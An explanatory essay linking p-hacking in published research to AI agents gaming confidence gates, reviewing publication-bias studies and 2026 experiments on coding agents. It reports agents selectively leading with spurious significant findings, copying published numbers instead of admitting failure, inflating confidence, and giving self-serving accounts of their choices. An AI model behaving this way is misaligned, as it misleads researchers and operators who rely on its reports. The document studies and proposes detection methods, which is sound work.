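More evidence can also make an agent more likely to act, even when there is no gate to pass. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions with unpredictable answers, such as whether a share price would be higher in ten trading days. The models could give a forecast, search the web, or decline to answer because nobody could know. They gave a forecast 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, 14.8% when they also saw two prices, and 54.0% when they saw a full panel of market indicators.

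In a further experiment, models were about as likely to give a forecast when every figure in the panel was false (36.8% of panels) as when the figures were real (37.6%). With a shorter panel of real figures, the rate was 24.5%. In a test on seven models, the rate rose from 0% with no indicators to 32% with four and 50% with seven. Most of these indicators are calculated from the same price history, so the models were responding partly to one piece of evidence presented several times.

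Individual models varied widely around the averages. When Aggarwal compared real and invented panels, three Claude models accounted for most of the effect, while four other models never gave a forecast and three nearly always did. Aggarwal calls giving a forecast "commitment", which is a rather strong word because most forecasts were close to 50%. If only forecasts at least 15 points away from 50% are counted, the commitment rate with a full panel falls from 54.0% to 7.5%.

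This is a different problem from padding evidence to pass a gate. Aggarwal supplied the panels, and the models had no required number of items to reach. An agent that pads its list does so because the gate counts the items. Removing the gate would remove that reason, but it wouldn't stop a model from being swayed by an impressive panel. The two problems could combine if one agent pads its evidence and another model decides whether to approve it.

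Telling a model to insist on good evidence has had mixed results. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told seven models that their answers were wrong, sometimes correctly. Five models were more likely to give in when the user named a textbook, without giving any of its contents, than when the user simply disagreed. Naming a textbook also made four models worse at telling valid corrections from false ones, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong.

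Basta and colleagues then gave three of the models a prompt they call "evidence-gated revision", which told them to change an answer only for an argument or fact that survived re-examination. It set no required count of evidence and included no outside check. When users claimed authority, the prompt reduced how often Llama 3.3 70B accepted false corrections from 97% to 11%, but it also reduced how often the model accepted valid ones from 99% to 38%. Llama was the only model that became better at telling valid corrections from false ones, and part of that gain came from its having previously accepted almost every correction. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept any correction, right or wrong, and Ministral 3 3B hardly changed how often it gave in. For the two models that responded, the prompt worked mainly like a higher threshold, blocking valid corrections along with false ones.

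## What significance thresholds did to published research

The best evidence that a threshold can distort reports comes from academic publishing, where anyone can collect thousands of results along with their scores. Most of this work uses the z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). If the absolute value of the z-statistic is above 1.96, the p-value is below 0.05. This cutoff is only a convention, so results slightly above it should be about as common as results slightly below it.

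Gerber and Malhotra (2008), in *Do Statistical Reporting Standards Affect What Is Published?*, made this comparison for two leading political science journals. If there were no publication bias, an imbalance as large as the one they found would have a 1 in 32 billion chance of occurring.

Those odds measure how certain the imbalance is, not how large. In *Methods Matter* (2020), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes measured its size using Gerber and Malhotra's data on political science and sociology. They found more than twice as many z-statistics between 1.96 and 2.16 as between 1.76 and 1.96.

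In *Attractive Models*, a blog post about a draft of the political science paper, Healy (2006) gave two reasons for the gap: journals don't like to publish negative results, and authors search for results that cross the threshold. Gerber and Malhotra's test couldn't separate these causes, and their definition of publication bias covered both. According to a BITSS summary, *Do statistical reporting standards affect what is published?*, they listed four routes to bias: editors may reject insignificant results, and authors may withhold them, collect more data when a result narrowly misses significance, or try different analyses until one produces a significant result.

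### What selection alone can produce

In *Star Wars* (2016), Brodeur, Lé and colleagues tried to separate the effect of researchers' choices from that of journals' preferences. They examined 50,000 tests from three of the most prestigious economics journals. The distribution of z-statistics had two humps, with fewer p-values than expected between 0.10 and 0.25 and more just below 0.05. They argued that journals' preference for strong results could thin out the weak ones but couldn't create a valley followed by a second hump. They concluded that researchers had made some results significant by choosing favourable analyses, and estimated that this accounted for 10–20% of barely significant results.

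The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Star Wars at Central Banks* (2021) pointed out a mistake in this argument. Selective publication can produce two humps by itself. *Corrigendum to "Star Wars"* (Roodman, Brodeur and colleagues, 2026), which a critic wrote with the original team, gives an example in which none of the effects studied is real, and journals publish every significant result but only a tenth of the others. Of 1,000 tests, 50 are significant by chance and are published, along with 95 of the remaining 950. The published z-statistics then have one peak at zero and a taller one at 1.96, although nobody changed an analysis. About a third of the published results are significant, all of them false positives.

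Roodman and colleagues still doubt that selection explains the whole pattern in economics. In *Comment on "Star Wars"*, Gorajek and Malin (2021) compiled new data to check other questionable assumptions behind the method, and their findings supported the original conclusions.

A well-known result in psychology has a similar weakness. Masicampo and Lalande (2012) collected 3,627 p-values between 0.01 and 0.10 from three journals. They found more between 0.045 and 0.050 than a smooth curve fitted to the whole range would predict. Lakens objected, in *What p-hacking really looks like*, that publication bias makes the number of p-values drop sharply above 0.05, so no single smooth curve should fit. Suppose researchers who don't p-hack obtain 100 results in a narrow band on each side of 0.05, and journals publish all of those below it but only 40 of those above. A smooth curve has to pass near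 70 at the threshold, so the number of results just below it exceeds the curve by about 30. Psychologists may still have p-hacked, but this surplus is poor evidence that they did.

### Differences between research methods

Brodeur, Cook and Heyes collected 21,740 tests from 684 articles that 25 economics journals published in 2015 and 2018. They compared four ways of estimating cause and effect:

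- Randomised trials assign a treatment by chance.
- Difference-in-differences compares changes over time in affected and unaffected groups.
- Regression discontinuity compares people just either side of a cut-off, such as a pass mark.
- Instrumental variables relies on an outside influence on the supposed cause, such as distance to the nearest college in a study of education and pay.

Among z-statistics within 0.2 of 1.96, difference-in-differences had 25% more significant results than insignificant ones, instrumental variables had 18% more, and regression discontinuity had 3% more. Randomised trials had slightly fewer significant results than insignificant ones. Across all four methods, the ratio of significant to insignificant results was 1.10, compared with more than 2 in political science and sociology.

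They also estimated how many results were missing below the thresholds. They assumed that nobody needs to p-hack a result with a z-statistic above 5, fitted a curve to those results, and used it to predict how many weaker results there should have been. About 16% of the insignificant results from instrumental variables were missing, compared with 1.5% for randomised trials.

Two details fit the idea that researchers respond to thresholds. The surplus disappeared at a p-value of 0.01, where researchers have less to gain because their results have already met the 0.05 threshold. Papers using instrumental variables also had a surplus of F-statistics just over 10, the level above which researchers conventionally treat an instrument as strong enough.

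Simonsohn, who had reviewed the paper for the journal, agreed in *p-hacking fast and slow* (2020) that the uneven counts were evidence of selective reporting. But he argued that a literature with more bunching isn't necessarily less trustworthy. Suppose a researcher drops 57 of 25,000 observations and runs the analysis again. The p-value moves only slightly, so if small changes like this eventually bring it below 0.05, it will be just below. Simonsohn calls this slow p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, the researcher compares unrelated treatments or outcomes and gets an entirely new p-value each time, so a significant one could be anywhere below 0.05.

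If there is no real effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level give a 30% chance of at least one significant result. A tenth of the significant results have p-values between 0.045 and 0.050, the same share as when only one test is run. In Simonsohn's simulation, slow p-hacking (where the p-value changes little from one analysis to the next) and fast p-hacking (where it changes a lot) both raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 30%, but only slow p-hacking made p-values bunch just below 0.05. Rerunning an AI agent from scratch is more like fast p-hacking, so it may leave no cluster of scores just above a confidence threshold.

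Simonsohn suspects that fast p-hacking is more common in experiments, which would make randomised trials look less p-hacked than they are. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes replied that trials have more collaborators who could witness p-hacking, that researchers register trials in advance and report them to funders, and that a failed trial is hard to discard. Simonsohn called these good arguments but said nobody knows how common each kind of p-hacking is.

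He also objects to the curve behind the 16% and 1.5% estimates. Economists often run placebo tests, such as checking whether an election affected violence that occurred before the election. When a literature mixes these tests with tests of real effects, the distribution of its test statistics can have two humps even if researchers report everything. Fitting a curve with a single hump would make it look as if results were missing. The estimates of missing results are therefore less reliable than the raw counts near 1.96.

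Rounding in published papers can also distort the raw counts. If a paper reports an effect of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.02, the z-statistic appears to be exactly 2, just above the threshold, but before rounding it could have been anything from 1.4 to 3.0. Like a model's habit of stating 0.95, rounding can produce a pile-up that has nothing to do with the threshold. When Kranz and Pütz (2022) corrected for rounding in a comment on *Methods Matter*, the evidence of bunching at 0.05 vanished for difference-in-differences but remained for instrumental variables. In a reply with the same title (2022), Brodeur, Cook and Heyes described the result that vanished as their "shakiest finding".

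### Authors or journals

A surplus of published results could come from authors or from journals, since every published result passes through both. In *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias*, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues (2023) separated the two using manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal that accepts 6% of submissions. They collected 20,206 tests from 543 papers, of which the journal rejected 381 and accepted 162. For the accepted papers, they used both the first and final drafts.

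The initial submissions already had a surplus of results just past the 0.10 and 0.05 thresholds. The table shows how the share of significant results differed between groups of papers, counting only z-statistics within 0.3 of each threshold. The figures are in percentage points and are adjusted for the editor, the research method and the authors' characteristics.

| Comparison | At 0.10 | At 0.05 |
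|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the editor without review, compared with sent to reviewers | +11.9 | +2.2 |
| Strongly positive reviews, compared with recommendations to reject | +4.6 | +8.3 |
| Final drafts of accepted papers, compared with first drafts | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| Accepted papers, compared with all rejected papers | −1.3 | 0.0 |

Editors tended to reject papers whose results only just passed the 0.10 threshold. Reviewers seem to have favoured papers that just passed 0.05, although that difference could be due to chance. Accepted and rejected papers had about the same share of barely significant results. The margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so peer review may still have had a modest effect, but it can't have created the surplus of barely significant results that was already there when the papers were submitted.

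Authors may have produced the surplus because they expected editors and reviewers to want significant results. Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues surveyed 143 economists, who on average rated the importance of statistical significance to editors and reviewers at 8 out of 10. When asked about the previous five years, 46% said they had reported only some of the outcomes they had examined, 24% had changed a hypothesis to fit the results, and 17% had excluded or reclassified data after seeing how doing so affected the results. These figures are probably underestimates, since people don't like to admit to these practices.

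Authors also select which results to report, without changing any. In the same survey, 30% had stopped a study after finding no effect, and 27% had decided not to submit a paper for that reason. Each extra point on the 10-point scale of importance was associated with an 8-percentage-point rise in the share who had done at least one of these. In *No editors -> no publication bias?*, Clancy describes similar evidence from a 2014 study by Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits. Social scientists never wrote up most of their null results, but journals published the ones they did write up at about the same rate as positive results. A filter can therefore shape a record because people withhold what they expect it to reject, even if it rejects little for that reason.

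The evidence against authors is incomplete. Many of the papers had probably been submitted to other journals first, and their authors may have revised them to please earlier reviewers. Rounding is a more serious concern. After correcting for it, Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues found almost no evidence of p-hacking in the initial submissions with most of their formal tests, although the overall shape of the distribution hardly changed. De Gendre and Salamanca (2025), in *Reproduction Report on "Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias"*, found that some results depended on the choice of test and on papers that contributed many estimates. Their own tests supported the claims that papers rejected without review had more bunching and that first and final drafts were similar.

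### The same two causes in a pipeline

In an AI pipeline, the agent produces outputs and the gate filters them. Suppose an agent's honest confidence reports would put 120 outputs slightly below a gate at 0.80 and 120 slightly above it. If the agent raises 60 of the lower reports to get those outputs through, there will be 180 above the gate and 60 below. If the agent instead reports honestly but the pipeline deletes 80 of the blocked outputs from its log, the log will contain 120 above and 40 below. In both cases, the ratio of outputs above the gate to outputs below it is three to one.

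If the agent inflated its reports, the operator has to change the agent's incentives or correct its scores. If the pipeline deleted outputs, the accepted ones are as reliable as before, and the operator only has to keep a complete log. An operator who mistakes deletion for inflation might retrain an honest agent, or lower its scores and needlessly send good work to human reviewers.

Operators are better placed than most people who study journals, because they can record every report before the gate acts on it. Those reports would be equivalent to the manuscripts submitted to the *Journal of Human Resources*. But the record also has to include abandoned runs, which correspond to null results that nobody wrote up.

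The survey of economists also suggests that changing the filter may not work immediately, because authors act on what they believe editors want. A model trained against a confidence threshold may be just as slow to change its behavior.

### Clinical trials and registered reports

If incentives cause the distortion, it should vary with what researchers have at stake. Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) tested this in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*, using the main outcomes of drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Phase II trials test for signs that a drug works, and phase III trials are usually larger and provide the main evidence for approval.

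The number of results jumped at the 0.05 threshold in phase III trials run by small companies, but results did not generally cluster just past it. Phase III trials also had a larger share of significant results than phase II trials. Some of this difference is expected, because companies tend to continue with drugs that did well in phase II. This selection explained almost all of the difference for large companies but left some of it unexplained for small ones. Small companies may depend more on a single drug, though they could also differ from large ones in other ways.

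Without the linked phase II results, the extra successes in phase III could easily have looked like p-hacking. A pipeline that sends only its most promising drafts to a final check will also have a high pass rate there, even if every report is honest.

Registered reports go further and make acceptance independent of the result. Before the researchers collect any results, the journal reviews their plan and commits to publishing the study. They no longer lose a publication if the result is insignificant, so they have much less reason to p-hack or abandon the paper.

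Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. If ordinary studies also succeeded 44% of the time, and selection alone caused the gap, about 54 of every 56 negative results would have to be missing from the literature. P-hacking would lower that number, because it turns some negative results into positive ones.

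The comparison doesn't prove that the usual incentives caused the whole gap. Researchers chose which format to use, and they may prefer registered reports for ideas they consider doubtful. Many registered reports were also replications of earlier findings, some of which were already distrusted. The format weakens the incentives to p-hack and to withhold results at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. Still, differences in the hypotheses tested would have to be extreme to explain such a large gap on their own.

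### Low power and failed replications

Significance thresholds are one reason many published findings have failed when other researchers repeated the study. Low statistical power is another. Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if the effect it is looking for is real. Small samples and noisy measurements reduce it. Brodeur, Cook and Heyes cite a 2017 study by Ioannidis and co-authors, which found that in many areas of economics, nearly 90% of results come from underpowered studies.

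Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true, and nobody p-hacks. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, they get 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so 64% of the significant results are real. With 20% power, they get 20 true positives and still 45 false ones, so only 31% are real. P-hacking can do similar damage to well-powered research. If power is 80% but p-hacking raises the false-positive rate to 30%, there are 270 false positives, and 23% of significant results are real.

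Honest researchers with small samples could produce a literature in which most findings are false. Replications with 20% power would also miss four out of five real effects, so a failed one wouldn't show that the original finding was wrong.

Power also affects how many results fall on each side of 1.96. Replicability Index explains in *Publication Bias* that results just above 1.96 should outnumber those just below it when power is higher than about 50%, and be outnumbered when power is lower. If every economics study had about 68% power, the ratio of 1.10 would appear without any bias. But if most studies are underpowered, an unbiased literature would have a ratio below 1, and 1.10 understates the bias. Power can't plausibly explain the ratio of more than 2 in political science and sociology, because the true effects would have to be more than five times their standard errors, and results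 that strong would hardly ever fall near 1.96.

A significance threshold also exaggerates effect sizes when power is low. Suppose a true effect is the same size as its standard error, which gives a study about 17% power. An estimate in the right direction is then significant only if it is at least 1.96 times the true effect. This happens even when the researchers do nothing wrong, because the threshold selects estimates that happened to be high. A confidence gate can have the same effect on the outputs of an honest agent. If the agent's stated confidence varies at random around its true chance of being right, the outputs that pass will tend to be those whose scores happened to be too high, so they will be right less often than their scores imply.

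## How far the comparison with p-hacking holds

AI agents that analyse data can literally p-hack. A coding agent, which writes and runs its own programs, can load a dataset, try dozens of statistical models and write up one of them within minutes. If it chooses which result to report by p-value, it is gaming the same significance threshold as researchers who p-hack.

Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026), in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, ran 640 sessions in which coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI reanalysed data from published studies that had found little or no effect. Eight prompts put different kinds of pressure on the agents. Under ordinary instructions, the agents mostly stayed close to the published estimates, and they refused when openly asked to make the result significant. But when a prompt asked for the upper bound of plausible estimates, and presented this as careful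 reporting of uncertainty, they tried many specifications (choices of variables, sample and model) and picked the most extreme. Their refusals therefore depended more on the wording of the request than on its effect on the result.

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. They ran each agent 20 times with a neutral prompt, then ran both another 20 times with an instruction to select the defensible results that best matched the hypothesis.

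| Agent | Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | Runs that concluded it was supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 18.7%, rising to 26.0% | 2 of 20, rising to 18 of 20 |
| Codex | 23.4%, rising to 24.7% | 3 of 20, rising to 5 of 20 |

The instruction reversed Claude Code's verdicts but barely changed its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias lies in interpretation, not estimation. But selective reporting by a human would produce much the same pattern. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 specifications per run under the neutral prompt. A researcher who runs 53 regressions and builds a paper on the few that suit the hypothesis also leaves the full set of estimates unchanged.

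They also suggest that Claude Code reached its new verdicts by leaving out rules for deciding what would count as support. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of the 20 plans contained such a rule, and none of those 11 runs found support. Under the confirmatory prompt, only eight plans did. However, writing down a rule in advance was little protection under the confirmatory prompt. Eighteen runs found support and only 12 plans lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have found support.

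Giving the agent an opinion had less effect than giving it an instruction. When the prompt described the agent as a researcher who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws, neither agent's estimates shifted detectably, and the number of supporting verdicts rose only to five for Claude Code and four for Codex.

### Significant results from data with no effects

Those experiments used real data, so some of the significant results could have been true. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, ruled this out by simulating a trial of an employment programme that had no effect. Each of 100 datasets contained 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, measured after 6 and 12 months. In the prompt, they told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding" to motivate its next study. They let the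 agent explore the data freely and asked it to discuss the exploratory nature of its findings.

| Agent | Reports that led with a significant result | Median number of tests stated | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 97 of 99 | 90 | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 88 of 100 | 312 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 342 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 378 | 35% |

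The last two columns cover only the reports that led with a significant result. A single test chosen in advance would have been significant on about five datasets in 100. But testing every outcome once at each follow-up takes 18 tests, and an agent that also tries subgroups will nearly always have something significant to report. The two Claude models reported more tests than GPT-6 Luna but led with a significant result less often, so the agents probably differed more in what they put first than in what they found.

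### Measuring selection by replaying the agent

A p-value that an agent picked from hundreds overstates the evidence by an amount that depends on how the agent picked it. Nobody can write down the rule by which a language model chooses an analysis. Gunsilius and colleagues estimate the effect of that rule by rerunning the agent on other data, a method they call selective replay.

Suppose an agent reports an analysis with a p-value of 0.02, and imagine 1,000 similar datasets with no real effect. The same analysis would give a p-value of 0.02 or lower on about 20 of them. Say the agent chooses to report it on 10 of those 20, but on only 98 of the other 980. Of these 108 reports, 10 (9.3%) have a p-value of 0.02 or lower, so the corrected p-value is 0.093.

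In general, if p is the reported p-value, a is the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when its p-value is p or lower, and b is its chance of choosing it otherwise, then

corrected p-value = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The selection multiplier is the corrected p-value divided by the reported one, or about 4.6 in this example. It equals the agent's chance of choosing the analysis when the result looks at least this good (50%), divided by its overall chance of choosing it (10.8%). A multiplier of 1 means the choice didn't depend on the result.

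A researcher has one dataset rather than 1,000, so the method creates others from it:

1. The researcher runs the agent on the full data and keeps the code for the analysis it reports.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each much smaller than the full dataset, and runs the saved code on each. This step is cheap. In some experiments, the agent took up to 157,000 times as long to choose an analysis as the code took to run.
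3. The p-values from the saved code divide the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is at or below the original, and all the others.
4. A fresh copy of the agent, with the original prompt and no memory of earlier runs, analyses subsamples from both groups.
5. Each copy states the model and hypothesis it chose, then judges whether they match the original. The share of matches in the favourable group estimates a, and the share in the other group estimates b.

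No observation appears twice in a subsample, because an agent might notice duplicates and change its behaviour. In early trials, agents noticed when the documentation gave the wrong sample size, so the researchers updated the documentation for every replay.

In a test of the method on the immigration question, the prompt described a group that favours open immigration asking GPT-6 Luna for its most compelling finding. Luna reported that support for helping the unemployed was lower in countries with more immigrants, with a p-value of 0.012. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favourable replays and 32 of 500 others, which gives a multiplier of 2.4 and a corrected p-value of 0.030, so the finding remained statistically significant. During its search, Luna had described its further regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision", but the replays show that its choice did depend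 on the results, so an agent's account of its own motives can't replace the measurement.

Selection also varied with the model and the task. One prompt asked agents for the most statistically compelling finding about New Jersey's 1992 minimum-wage rise, using data from a well-known study of fast-food restaurants. GPT-6 Luna's multiplier was 1.7, and in replays it chose each measure of employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a multiplier of 1.00. It nearly always declined to lead with the most compelling result, and chose the same analysis about 90% of the time whether or not the subsample favoured it. But it had led with a false finding on 74 of the 100 simulated trials, so its restraint in one study is weak evidence that it will show restraint in another.

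### How well the correction works

The table shows how often GPT-6 Luna's findings were significant before and after the correction. For the real studies, the researchers shuffled who had received the treatment or invented a treatment that nobody received, so any effect the model found was false.

| Data | Agent's own p-value | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated trial, no effect | 98.0% | 5.1% |
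| Three real studies, false treatment | 97.1% | 5.9% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% |
| Simulated trial, employment raised by 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% |

False findings fell to about the 5% that a valid test allows, but that doesn't show that the method estimated each p-value precisely. In 19 of the 99 simulated trials with no effect, the method counted the finding as not significant by default because no replay chose the original analysis again. Even with 640 replays per dataset, the 95% intervals for the corrected p-values had an average width of 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. The correction also misses some real effects. A test of employment chosen in advance would have detected the smaller effect 79% of the time.

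The method assumes that the agent's code does what the agent says it does, and that the agent reports and compares its analyses truthfully, which Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". The method also assumes that the analysis would give a valid p-value if someone had chosen it in advance, that the people or groups in the data are independent of one another, and that nobody revised the prompt after seeing results. A researcher who reads the first report and asks for something stronger adds a human choice that the replays can't reproduce.

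The agent must also choose the original analysis reasonably often, and its choices on small subsamples must resemble its choices on the full data. The second requirement is hard to verify. In a subsample a tenth the size of the original, a z-statistic of 3 shrinks to about 0.95. A real effect that the agent noticed in the full data may therefore go unnoticed in the replays, however many are run.

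Agents sometimes correct their own p-values, but not reliably. In the minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1 Sol counted the 26 tests it had run and applied a standard correction, which raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. Replaying the search gave 0.053. On subsamples of the same data, Sol counted anywhere from 6 to 194 tests, so the size of its correction depended on where its search happened to lead. In the simulated trials, Sol and both Claude models corrected nearly all their significant findings somewhere in the report, but no agent gave the corrected value in the opening of more than a quarter of its reports of significant findings.

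### Conditions that gates share with publishing

Researchers p-hack when they know the cutoff, gain from passing it, can influence their score, and face little checking of how they got it. Confidence gates meet these conditions to different degrees.

Most researchers know the 0.05 cutoff, and language models have learned it from research papers. The instructions for the minimum-wage task didn't mention 0.05, but the p-values from GPT-6 Luna's replays still bunched just below it. No confidence threshold is as widely known, so an agent can aim for a gate's threshold only if it has learned the number. An agent that hasn't learned it can still inflate every confidence level it reports. Hiding the threshold therefore makes gaming less precise, but it also removes the cluster of reports near the threshold that might have revealed the gaming.

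The comparison is weakest on the reward for passing, since a deployed model gains nothing lasting from having its output accepted. But the agents in the simulated trials p-hacked without any reward. They faced no fee, gate or later round, and were simply asked for a compelling finding. An agent's p-hacking can therefore have a different cause from a researcher's. A gate might likewise lead an agent to overstate its certainty just because the prompt asks for answers it is sure of, although these experiments didn't test that. If the prompt is the cause, an operator may be able to fix the agent's behaviour by rewording it, whereas rewording a researcher's instructions wouldn't remove the need to publish.

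An agent that states its own confidence has more control over its score than a researcher has over a p-value. If the pipeline uses token probabilities or a separate checker instead, the agent has to change its answer or influence the checker to raise its score.

Checking is weak in both settings. Journal reviewers rarely rerun an analysis, and a gate exists so that nobody has to look at the outputs it accepts. But a pipeline can keep a complete log of what the agent did, whereas nobody has a comparable record of how human researchers reached their published results. Gunsilius and colleagues classified every step in more than 2,900 of the minimum-wage replays and found that 97.9% of the agents had run an analysis before writing any of it into a saved script.

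### Differences that affect gaming and detection

Four differences between p-values and confidence reports change how easy gaming is, or how easy it is to find.

| Difference | Gaming | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| An agent can state confidence without computing it | Easier | Harder |
| Honest confidence has no known distribution | Little effect | Harder |
| Many outputs can later be marked right or wrong | Harder, if the marks affect the agent's reward | Easier |
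| An agent can be rerun | Easier | Easier |

A researcher with a p-value of 0.07 has to find another analysis to get to 0.04, and there may not be one, whereas an agent can state a higher confidence without doing any more work. Anyone with the data and code can recompute a p-value, but an auditor may have no calculation to repeat for a stated confidence of 0.85. Retry loops and evidence counts are closer to p-hacking, because the agent has to produce another run or source that passes.

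A p-value has this advantage only if someone recomputes it, because an agent can state a statistic it never calculated, just as it can state a confidence. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Both agents recognised this every time. When the researchers added the original paper to the files, Claude Code's accuracy on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90.0%, because the agents tended to copy the published number instead of saying that they couldn't reproduce it.

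The lack of a known distribution for honest confidence reports is a bigger obstacle to detection. When there is no real effect, the p-values from a valid test chosen in advance are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Researchers can therefore tell that 97 significant results in 99 trials is far too many, and the formula for the corrected p-value also relies on this even spread. Honest confidence reports can have almost any distribution and still be calibrated. A calibrated agent might report 0.82 on most of its answers, which would look like gaming if the gate were at 0.80, even though every report is accurate.

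This difference doesn't help an agent inflate the confidence in any particular report, but it means an operator can't detect inflation from the distribution of reports alone.

Grading outputs partly makes up for this. If an agent reports 0.85 confidence on 100 answers and gets only 70 right, the shortfall is too large to be chance, since a calibrated agent would do that badly less than once in a thousand batches. A published p-value of 0.03 can't be graded this way, because it isn't a prediction about one event. But grading discourages gaming only if the results affect how the agent is rewarded, and it can't show whether the agent inflated its confidence or was already overconfident.

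Rerunning helps both the agent's developer and the auditor. Another attempt takes little effort, so a developer or a retry loop can keep trying until something passes. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligoric and Shah, 2026) describes the same problem in research that uses language models to generate or label data, where a researcher can adjust the prompt and settings until the desired result appears. It proposes that researchers register their plan in advance and carry it out on the next model, because they can't tune a prompt on a model that isn't available yet.

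An agent can start again from the same prompt with no memory of its last attempt, but researchers can't forget the data they have seen and start the study again. Auditors can therefore use a test on agents that nobody can perform on a human. An operator could run an agent on the same tasks with and without a threshold in its prompt. If it reported confidence of at least 0.80 on 60% of runs with the threshold and on 40% without it, the threshold would have made a passing report 1.5 times as likely. This ratio resembles the selection multiplier, but it doesn't require a known distribution of honest reports. The operator would still have to grade the answers, since the threshold might have led the agent to work harder, which could justify the higher confidence.

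Such measurements can go out of date quickly. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment that assigned agents opinions about immigration. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13 of 18 agents with an anti-immigration role found that immigration significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration role found a significant increase. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, no agent in either role found a significant result that matched its assigned view. An operator who has measured how one model responds to a gate will need to repeat the test on its successor.

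## Caliper tests for confidence reports

The reports closest to the threshold might reveal inflation even though the overall distribution can't. A caliper test, which Gerber and Malhotra used to compare journal results, uses only these reports. An agent that ignores a threshold of 0.80 has no reason to report 0.81 much more often than 0.79, so a large surplus just above 0.80 suggests that the threshold has affected the reports.

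### The procedure

The analyst chooses a band width and counts the reports in the bands just below and just above the threshold. A report exactly at the threshold counts as above, because the gate accepts it. The analyst then uses a binomial test to calculate the chance of getting at least that many reports above the threshold if each were equally likely to fall on either side. The test is one-sided because only a surplus above the threshold would suggest gaming.

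Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the bands on either side are 0.03 wide. An agent makes 100 reports between 0.77 and 0.83, and 60 of them are above the threshold. A fair coin would give at least 60 heads in 100 tosses about 3% of the time, so the surplus is significant at the usual 5% level.

The analyst has some freedom in choosing the width. According to Replicability Index, Gerber and Malhotra recommended widths of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the threshold. With a 10% width and the significance threshold of 1.96, the test compares z-statistics between 1.764 and 1.96 with those between 1.96 and 2.156. An analyst who tries all four widths and reports only the most striking result is p-hacking, so it is best to fix the width before looking at the counts.

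The binomial calculation also assumes that the reports are independent. The confidence reports for ten findings from one code review, or for five retries at one task, may all be high for the same reason. The analyst can keep one report per task or use a method that accounts for the grouping.

### Sloping distributions

A probability of one half is right only if honest reports are equally common on both sides of the threshold. Suppose they become steadily more common as confidence rises, and are twice as common at 0.85 as at 0.75. Then 55% of the honest reports within 0.03 of the 0.80 threshold fall above it. The chance that at least 60 out of 100 do so is about 0.18, so the same split is no longer significant.

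Collecting more data makes this problem worse. If 55% of honest reports fall above the threshold and the analyst assumes 50%, the test gives a false alarm about 24% of the time with 100 reports in the bands and about 93% of the time with 1,000. With a larger sample, the test detects the slope more reliably and counts it as gaming.

Narrower bands reduce the effect of the slope but contain fewer reports. Schneck (2017), in *Examining publication bias*, measured this trade-off by simulating collections of 100 and 1,000 studies. In the biased collections, simulated researchers who missed significance gathered new data up to nine more times, or tried up to seven combinations of control variables. The table gives estimates for studies that share one true effect. Its detection rates are for the version with new data, when about 19% of the studies were significant only because of these extra attempts.

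| Band width, as a share of the threshold | False alarms, 100 studies | False alarms, 1,000 studies | Bias detected, 100 studies | Bias detected, 1,000 studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0% | 57% |
| 5% | 0.8% | 3.1% | 13% | 64% |
| 10% | 1.9% | 4.5% | 30% | 68% |
| 15% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 39% | 69% |

With 100 studies, the test missed most of the bias at every width. With 1,000, it did much better, but the widest band shown gave more false alarms than the test's intended 5%. Schneck recommends the 5% width for large collections of studies on different questions. Detection rates were about 18 percentage points higher when researchers changed the control variables than when they gathered new data. This fits Simonsohn's distinction between slow and fast p-hacking.

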